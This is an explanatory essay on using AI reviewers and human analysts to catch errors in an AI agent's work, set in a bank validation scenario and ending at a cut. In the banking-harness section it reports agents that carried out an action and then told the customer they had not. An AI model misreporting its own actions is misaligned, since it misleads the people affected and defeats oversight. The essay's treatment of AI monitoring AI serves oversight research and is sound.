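The simplest AI reviewer is the same model run again with instructions to find faults. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave its answers to three reviewers. If a reviewer rejected an answer, the small model could revise it once.

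| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| Model from another family | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The same-model reviewer spoiled only three right answers because the first model kept its answer in the other 15 cases. Its 6-point gain could be due to chance, as could the gap between it and the reviewer from another family. The first model also made many errors that a reviewer could correct. In the bank, 95% of outputs are right, so at the same rates the same-model reviewer would fix about 9 of the 50 errors and spoil about 55 right outputs. A bank should therefore let such a reviewer flag outputs for a person to check, but not trigger automatic rewrites.

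A different model usually makes a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family from the one being checked, and least when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from using a different model and how much from using a better one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4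 reviews. A program matched review comments to planted errors, and nobody checked the results by hand.

An auditor's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Dong's auditor reviewed individual steps of scientific programs. When its task description covered the whole problem, it flagged 69% of correct steps, sometimes because they didn't solve the whole problem. With a description rewritten around the single step, it flagged only 36% of correct steps, but it also caught fewer of the faulty ones, 73% instead of 88%.

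A reviewer also needs its own data. If a different model receives only the agent's draft and the developers' note on the scorecard, it will have only two documents that agree about segment B. To check them, it needs the outcome records and an instruction to compare predicted with actual defaults in each segment.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, and a machine reviewer and an analyst each catch 60% of them. If they catch errors independently, the analyst is as likely to catch an error that the machine missed as any other:

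Errors that pass both = 100 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 16

If the analyst catches only 30% of what the machine missed, many more get through:

Errors that pass both = 100 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 28

Testing the two reviewers separately would not reveal the difference. An analyst who catches 48 of the 60 errors the machine caught and 12 of the 40 it missed still has an overall catch rate of 60%. The team has to measure the analyst's catch rate on the errors the machine missed.

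Song's two AI reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors but only 31% of those that the same-model review had missed. Two independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have left about 54 of the 150 errors undetected, but these two left 65.

Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. In another of Dong's experiments, an AI auditor read short programs that had passed their visible tests, some of which contained silent errors. One reading caught 11% of the faulty programs. Eight readings together caught 30% but also flagged 16% of the correct programs. At those rates, the bank's analysts would receive 167 flagged outputs, only 15 of which would be wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on hardware designs, finds that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before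 their verdict improved the results more than any other change.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Language models learn from much of the same text, and they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

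Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared training may not be the only reason models agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that flawed questions could also cause this.

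Pooling every flag works better than voting, if someone has time to check them all. In Litvak's experiment, the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, but running the same model again found nothing new. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The district study in the scorecard case has the same kind of fault, so adding more AI reviewers might not expose it.

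Reviewers can also share an error because they rely on the same document. In a small trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI-written critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four people may have agreed more closely because they all read the same critique, not because they reached the same judgement independently.

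Sometimes the instructions leave a question open and every reviewer makes the same assumption. Three families of AI auditor all missed the same 57 of Dong's 110 faulty programs in every reading. Two AI raters later judged that the specification for 44 of these programs didn't settle what the program should do. In such cases, the team should fix the specification before adding another reviewer.

### A reviewer for a banking agent

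*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested a machine reviewer under banking conduct rules. The "harness" is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and who checks its actions. Huyut simulated a retail bank whose manual paraphrases EU rules, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days. Four open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, each handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations.

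In one harness, the agent had the manual and its tools but no reviewer. In another, the same model also acted as reviewer and had to approve every message and every action that would change something at the bank. A program scored the actions and messages, so the main results don't depend on an AI judge.

The reviewer cut violations by 33%, from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%. The rate of over-refusals, where the agent fails to do something it should, was 1.4% with the reviewer and 1.6% without it, although Huyut had predicted that the reviewer would make the agent too cautious. This measure counts only required actions that never happened, so it would miss a wrongful block that the agent later got past. With the reviewer, the models also had to read about 1.8 times as much text.

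Agents handled 66.7% of cases involving the 14-day withdrawal rule correctly with or without the reviewer, plausibly because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way. The reviewer did help with a 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments, raising correct handling from 69% to 88%. A few lines of code could apply both limits exactly, so a bank should not leave either to a language model.

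The benefit also varied between models. The share of cases handled correctly rose by 8 points for one and not at all for another. All four models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning mode off, so stronger models might make fewer date errors or gain less from a reviewer.

Huyut also found that in 26% of violations, the agent denied the action it had just taken. For example, an agent would process a late withdrawal and then tell the customer that it couldn't. Two AI judges identified these cases, and Huyut checked a sample. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so both human and AI reviewers need to see the log of actions.

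### Critics that help a person

An AI reviewer can also help a person judge the work instead of passing or blocking it itself. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 comments from human and AI reviewers on 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised valid criticisms that people had missed, but they repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did. A team that already has one AI reviewer may therefore gain more from adding a person than from adding a second AI.

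People may become less careful when an AI has already checked the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what an AI assistant should show people who check facts. The AI alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations.

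Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning as well made them more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than people with no help when it was wrong. The search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Once participants had more practice, however, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

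These were online workers checking single sentences, so validators may react differently. But a machine reviewer that marks an output "passed" gives the analyst the same kind of verdict that caused trouble. It would be safer for the reviewer to show the records it compared and the calculations it made, and to withhold its verdict until the analyst has reached their own.

### Does machine review scale, or move the problem up a level?

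Once there are too many outputs for people to read, only another AI system can judge them all. Deterministic tests can also run on every output, but they can't assess an argument. In the invented bank, analysts who hurry through all 1,000 outputs catch 15 of the 50 errors. A machine with a 60% catch rate would flag 30 of the 50 for a few hundred dollars. Even if it misses many of the same errors as the analysts, it may be worth the price, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

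The argument against using a second AI system as a reviewer is that it needs supervision too. Even where regulators accept AI that monitors AI, someone has to choose the reviewer's model, write its instructions, decide what it may block, check its flags and retest it when the supplier changes the model.

Testing the second AI system with a third doesn't establish that the second is reliable. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted mistakes that they shared. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, better reviewers will catch more errors overall, but the errors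 that remain will be harder for any AI system to find.

Which case is stronger depends on the workflow, and a team can test it. Let p be the analyst's catch rate without a machine reviewer, m the machine's catch rate, and q the analyst's catch rate on errors the machine missed. If someone follows up and corrects everything the machine rightly flags, adding the machine leaves fewer errors when:

(1 − m) × (1 − q) < 1 − p

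Suppose an analyst working alone catches 60% of errors. If the machine also catches 60%, adding it helps as long as the analyst catches any of the errors it missed. If the machine catches only 30%, the analyst has to catch more than 43% of the rest. A weak machine reviewer can therefore make the final work worse if analysts check less carefully because of it.

To find out why q is low, the team can give two groups of analysts work containing seeded errors that the machine missed, and tell only one group that the machine passed it. If both groups miss the same errors, analysts and machine probably share a blind spot, and the team needs different source material or a new deterministic test. If only the informed group misses them, the team should hide the machine's verdict from analysts.

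The team also has to measure how often the machine reviewer flags correct outputs, and count the hours analysts spend on those flags and on testing and maintaining the reviewer. If those hours come close to what analysts would have spent reviewing the outputs themselves, and no fewer errors get through, machine review has only replaced the work of checking outputs with the work of supervising the reviewer.

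## Why people overseeing reliable systems miss errors

Some errors will still reach the analyst, however good the agent and its AI reviewer are. As the systems improve, those errors become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of them. At least four mechanisms can cause people to miss errors, and they call for different responses.

### Four ways to miss segment B

Suppose an agent's draft says that the scorecard's calibration is acceptable, although 45 borrowers in segment B defaulted and the model predicted 20. An analyst could come to approve the draft in any of these ways:

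- They never open the outcome records, because the last 40 drafts were fine. This is automation complacency.
- They open the records and see the gap, but accept the agent's explanation that the segment is too small to matter, without checking its size. This is automation bias.
- They open the records at the end of a long afternoon and read past the figures. Psychologists call this decline of attention over time the vigilance decrement.
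- They see the gap, feel some doubt and let it pass, because doubts like this have nearly always turned out to be false alarms. This is the effect of rare errors.

The approved draft looks the same in all four cases, but a team that keeps records of its reviews can often tell them apart:

| Mechanism | How it shows in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Complacency | Reviewers open fewer records and spend less time per output after a run of good ones |
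| Automation bias | Reviewers' wrong answers match the AI's, and they do better when they haven't seen its answer |
| Decline of attention | The catch rate falls during a session and recovers after a break |
| Rare errors | Reviewers flag fewer wrong outputs and also fewer right ones |

Automation bias particularly harms routing because it affects the cases sent to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. One form of AI help made people much more accurate on the questions the AI had got right, but gave no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong, where people were supposed to correct its answers.

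### Monitoring a system that behaves the same way all the time

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered by hand and managed fuel over four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other.

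After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant.

The second result makes it hard to attribute missed errors to a general decline in attention, since people who only had to monitor stayed attentive. Complacency appeared when people had other work to do at the same time. Most validators are in that position, with their own analyses to finish and a queue of drafts to approve. The first result is stronger evidence about steady reliability than about high reliability, although it is often taken to mean that people neglect a system because it is good. The group with constant reliability included people whose routine was constantly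 poor.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove complacency. Their definition of automation bias includes both following a system's wrong advice and overlooking a problem it didn't flag, so an analyst who misses segment B because the draft doesn't mention it fits both descriptions. The distinction still helps in choosing a response. Someone who never opened the records needs a reason to do so, while an analyst who opened them but deferred to the agent needs a reason to trust what they saw.

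Researchers have observed the vigilance decrement in people who watch for cyber intrusions, operate partly automated trains and control industrial processes. These jobs, like those in Bainbridge's control rooms, involve long, monotonous monitoring for something that rarely happens. The decrement should therefore affect a validator who checks a single report less than one who spends a day checking 80 short, similar outputs.

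### The arithmetic of rare errors

A fully attentive reviewer can still miss most errors. In signal detection theory, the share of errors a reviewer catches depends both on how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and, separately, on how much suspicion they need before they flag one.

Suppose that every output arouses some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer flags an output when suspicion exceeds a cutoff k, measured from the average for right outputs. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

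Catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

False-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. The cutoff that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is:

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln [ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

When errors become rarer, (1 − p)/p grows and the best cutoff rises. For a reviewer with d′ = 2, the results are:

| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cutoff | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
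|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible catches 84% of errors when half the outputs are wrong, but 32% when 5% are wrong. In the invented bank with 1,000 outputs and 50 errors, that means catching 16 errors and wrongly flagging 6 right outputs, for an accuracy of 96%. If the reviewer kept the cutoff used when half the outputs were wrong, they would catch 42 errors but wrongly flag 151 right outputs. Accuracy would fall to 84%, below the 95% that the bank would get without any review.

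In the last row, the catch rate recovers, and the only change is that a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. This offsets the 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the best cutoff returns to 1. Some misses are therefore a response to incentives. A reviewer whose manager counts every mistake equally, or who has to apologise to a model owner for each false alarm but never hears about the errors they missed, has good reason to let doubtful outputs pass.

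The bank's costs may call for a very different cutoff. In the earlier figures, an uncaught error costs $20,000 and a false alarm costs $300 for a recheck, a ratio of about 67. With these costs, the best cutoff is 0.37, at which the reviewer catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 35% of correct outputs. Few analysts would flag that much correct work without being told to, and a manager who saw them do it might conclude that they were bad at the job.

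Real reviewers may also have a much lower d′ than 2. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a panel of three AI agents gave to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. The planted errors made up about a quarter of the ratings. If only 5% had been wrong, experts with the same d′ who aimed to maximise their accuracy would have caught about 2% of the errors. When errors are rare and hard to recognise, approving nearly everything is the most accurate policy.

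Low sensitivity isn't always the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, covers both whether the cues to a problem are accessible to the overseer and whether the overseer can detect them. An analyst who receives a draft without the table of defaults by segment has a d′ close to zero for problems in segment B, however carefully they read it.

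A team needs to record false alarms as well as caught errors to tell whether its reviewers struggle to recognise errors or are reluctant to report them. Suppose two reviewers both catch 32% of errors, but differ in d′, a measure of how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs. One wrongly flags 0.7% of correct outputs and has a d′ of 2, so this reviewer can recognise errors but is reluctant to report them. The other wrongly flags 16% and has a d′ of about 0.5. This reviewer struggles to recognise errors, so changing the consequences of misses and false alarms would mostly produce more false alarms.

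### What happens when people look for rare targets

People seem to shift their cutoff as the theory predicts. Wolfe and colleagues found that people doing visual search tasks miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) finds the same effect in people who label images to train AI systems. As the researchers made targets more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, so at least part of the change was in how readily people reported a target. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one. When 90% of images contained one, they wrongly reported a target in more than half of the images without one.

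Asking several people and taking the majority view usually reduced both kinds of mistake, but not in those two conditions, because voting increases misses when each person misses more than half of the targets. If three people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, at least two of them miss it 57% of the time. A bank that has three analysts vote on each output could have the same problem if each analyst catches fewer than half of the errors. As with AI reviewers, following up every output that any analyst flags would catch more errors than voting.

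Labelling images differs from reviewing analysis because each label is a quick judgement with no argument to follow. The prevalence effect might be weaker when a reviewer has hours and can reopen a doubtful case. But even a reviewer with unlimited time has to decide how much doubt justifies raising a problem with the model's owner, and how common errors are will still affect that decision.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

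People may also put in less effort because a better system makes effort less worthwhile. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a mathematical model of this choice and an experiment with recruiters, separate from the one with consultants. In the model, a person can follow the AI's advice with no effort or spend effort C to study the case and get it right. Being right is worth 1, so the person studies the case only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C.

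Say C is 0.2. If the AI's advice has a 25% chance of being wrong, the person studies the case and gets it right. If the AI improves and that chance falls to 15%, the person follows its advice and is wrong 15% of the time, so the better AI makes the final decision worse. This result assumes that effort always produces the right answer, although Dell'Acqua argues that a weaker version holds when effort only makes the right answer more likely.

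In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. One group had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

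Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, opened more of its sections and followed the AI less often. They were also more accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On the plain question of whether they made the right decision, the groups were close. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out these figures from the paper's regression results:

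| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% |
| 75% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74.4% |

The paper reports that both imperfect AIs improved recruiters' accuracy on average in this experiment. This contradicts the popular version, which Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with none.

The figures also suggest that recruiters were overruling the AI, which doesn't fit the image of someone asleep at the wheel. A recruiter who accepted all 32 of the better AI's recommendations would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it scored more than ten percentage points lower, so they must have overturned many correct recommendations. As Collins observes, they would have been more accurate if they had done nothing. When the AI was always right, so that recruiters could only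 make a mistake by overruling it, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the groups were given descriptions of their AI that differed in wording as well as in a number. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". Collins is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, which matter most here. Telling professionals that a system was good was enough to make them look at less of the evidence. This doesn't justify giving people a worse AI, because recruiters with the 75% AI put in more effort but did barely better than that AI did alone.

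### Programmers who were sure the code worked

The recruiters knew their AI was often wrong and had to decide on every application. Someone supervising an agent, by contrast, usually receives finished work that has already passed some checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation by having 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing it. In the remaining two it had a silent defect and passed the checks. Participants couldn't hand off a task until the checks passed, but were told in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

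In one task, the program had to calculate what each gym member owed, but the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The researchers traced what they did on each task:

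| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted test. Hardly anyone skipped the review. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen.

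In 34 (79%) of the 43 rated tasks where the defect remained, participants gave a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 that their solution met every requirement. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking them how sure they were. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest, though part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair code.

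More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), whereas experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Resolution rates varied even more between tasks, from 75% for the refunds to 8% (1 of 12 people) for a program that merged overlapping gym classes. In the gym program, the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the task required "less than", so classes that ran back to back were merged too. The scorecard's fault at 0.8 was the same kind of mistake.

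Rare defects can't explain these results, because four of each participant's six tasks began with defective code, but the participants didn't know that. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may also have contributed. They did extra checks just as often as before, but targeted them better and were better at recognising what they found. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine made them suspect a trap. The participants' confidence hardly changed.

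Participants seemed to become more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task that had failed its checks, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). If this result holds up, it suggests that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

The evidence for it is weak, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks, although the difference in their rates remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round caught 39%. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, the rate should have returned to about that level, not dropped to 9%. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups together caught 13 of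 35 defects, but the paper gives an overall rate of 40% after a visible failure, which would be 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

All the tasks were short and the stakes were low, which one participant gave as a reason for not trying harder. Professional validators would probably check more. But most of these reviews failed at working out what specifically could be wrong, and that gets harder as the analysis gets longer.

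### Approving requests unread

Agents that ask permission before each action give people many more chances to stop paying attention. People can develop "approval fatigue", the habit of approving repeated requests without reading them properly. Mitchell and colleagues say this happens partly because the person approving the agent's actions is usually also waiting for its result. Each request interrupts their own work, and the quickest way to get back to that work is to approve the request.

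The field evidence so far is mostly users' accounts of their own behaviour. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several described approving commands without examining them. One said they cared only whether the final result worked. They knew this was bad practice and said the problem was a lack of discipline rather than awareness. Another admitted to watching videos while the agent worked. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and so have less reason to read the requests that follow. Interviews can show that the habit exists, but not how often people approve something harmful.

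A rough calculation shows why users easily fall into the habit of approving requests at a glance. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, each takes 30 seconds to read properly, and one in 1,000 would do harm. Reading them all takes 100 minutes a day, while glancing at them takes about 7. On average, the user would read for more than eight hours over five days to come across one harmful request. If the user's time is worth $150 an hour and they catch 60% of harmful requests, each one they stop costs about $2,100 in reading time. That is worthwhile if the request would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have saved a file in the wrong folder. Even when careful reading is worthwhile overall, the user has to spend the time every day, while the loss it prevents may fall on someone else.

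All the mechanisms in this section contribute to approval fatigue. Approval requests are monotonous and compete with other work, the agent has usually been right, and harmful requests are rare. The log records a human approval for every action, whether or not anyone read the request.

### When checking less is the right choice

If a system is nearly always right, checking it less may be a sensible use of time. Several users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described it that way. They checked important work, let trivial work pass and spent the time they saved on something else. Poor detection doesn't by itself prove complacency, because a person with three tasks should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. With the costs used earlier, review saves more than it costs only when an output has more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong. If the bank's agent improved until 1% of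 its outputs were wrong, careful review of an average output would cost more than it saved.

The argument holds when the person deciding how much to check bears the cost of errors or has incentives that reflect it, which is often not true of employees. Suppose that reading an output carefully takes effort a reviewer values at $50 and catches 60% of errors, and that the bank pays a bonus for each error caught. The bonus has to exceed $1,667 to make careful reading worthwhile when 5% of outputs are wrong, and $8,333 when 1% are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which likewise concludes that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A bank that improves its agent without changing its reviewers' incentives should expect them to check less, even if they are behaving reasonably.

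People also need to know how often the system is wrong, and what they see during reviews can badly mislead them. For example, the reviewer with d′ = 2 catches 16 of 50 errors among 1,000 outputs. If they conclude that 1.6% of outputs are wrong and adjust their cutoff to match, they catch about 7 errors the next quarter. If they then adjust to a rate of 0.7%, they catch about 4 the quarter after that, even though the agent hasn't improved. Each adjustment is rational given the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, but that estimate counts only the errors they noticed. Random samples don't solve this if the same reviewer checks them with the same cutoff, so the estimate has to allow for the catch rate.

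Checking less because of last year's record makes sense only if the agent, its data and the kind of work are much the same this year, because otherwise the error rate may have changed. Average reliability is also misleading if errors are concentrated in the outputs where they do the most harm. If an agent gets 99% of appendix paragraphs right but only 90% of segment calibrations, its record justifies less checking only for the appendix.

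Total harm can rise even when each decision to check less is correct. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The same would happen at a bank that responded to its agent's improvement by producing far more analysis.

Where the conditions do hold, the bank should make the reduction in review official. It can let low-risk outputs pass without review, apart from a random sample, and record which ones nobody reviewed. This is better than requiring a signature on all 1,000 outputs while giving analysts strong reasons not to read them, because people who rely on the signatures will assume that someone read the outputs.

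## How to review an output so that errors are found

A reviewer's signature is informative only if people know what the reviewer did before signing. "Check it carefully" is too vague an instruction. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone did some extra checking, but many had no particular fault in mind and missed the one that was there. These steps, in this order, give a reviewer something definite to do:

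1. Write down the expected result before seeing the agent's.
2. Trace each main claim to its evidence.
3. Recompute one decisive figure independently.
4. Test the case most likely to break the conclusion.
5. Ask what is missing.
6. Record the grounds for accepting or rejecting the output.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on tasks much simpler than validation, so the argument for using all six rests partly on reasoning.

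### How a sound total hides a bad segment

The agent's draft repeats the developers' claim that the scorecard's calibration is acceptable, although segment B had 45 defaults against 20 predicted. Suppose the bank has four segments. The figures for B come from Ahmadi Achachlouei's case, and the rest are invented:

| Segment | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
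|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 76 | −14 | −1.5 |
| B | 20 | 45 | +25 | +5.6 |
| C | 60 | 52 | −8 | −1.0 |
| D | 30 | 29 | −1 | −0.2 |
| All | 200 | 202 | +2 | +0.1 |

The last column shows how surprising each gap is. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the predicted number:

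Gap in standard deviations ≈ (actual − predicted) / √predicted

For B, that is 25 / √20, or about 5.6. Borrowers often default together in a downturn, so real counts vary more than this formula implies, but a gap of that size still needs an explanation.

The developers' claim is true of the total, which differs from the prediction by only 1%. Small shortfalls in the other three segments offset the excess in segment B, and none of them is large enough to look odd. An analyst who distrusted the draft and recomputed the total would get the same figure and approve the claim with more confidence. Even if segment B doubled and the others stayed the same, the total would still be within two standard deviations of the prediction.

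The analyst can find the fault by asking, "For which borrowers would this claim be false?" That question leads them to request the defaults in each segment, and anyone can read that table in a minute once it exists. The fault matters even though the total is right, because B's borrowers default more than twice as often as the bank assumes, so the bank is probably lending to them too cheaply.

### Writing down the expected result first

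Before opening the draft, the analyst writes down what range of actual defaults would be acceptable. For a segment with 20 predicted defaults, two standard deviations either side gives a range of about 11 to 29. The analyst can then see that 45 defaults is clearly a problem, and is less likely to accept the agent's remark that the segment is small as an explanation.

Committing to an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think when they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

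Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once. Others had to answer first and could then change their minds, had to wait 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

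| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong, and forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, presumably because people who thought for themselves also rejected some good suggestions. A validation team would lose fewer good outputs if it rechecked doubtful ones before changing them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

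Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", meaning those who don't much enjoy mental effort.

Buçinca and colleagues had found a milder version of this. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. A pause gives people time to think but doesn't tell them what to look for, which may be why the results vary and why a review needs the later steps too.

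The reviewer also has to get the expected result from a source other than the AI's draft. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) studied 22 professional analysts as they checked analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. In one task, the AI had to find how many of the items bought in November were later returned. It counted units when it should have counted different products. One analyst looked through the data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out the expected answer, and approved the wrong result because the two matched. A validator can avoid this by setting the expected range from the model's specification or last year's outcomes.

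### Following a claim back to the records

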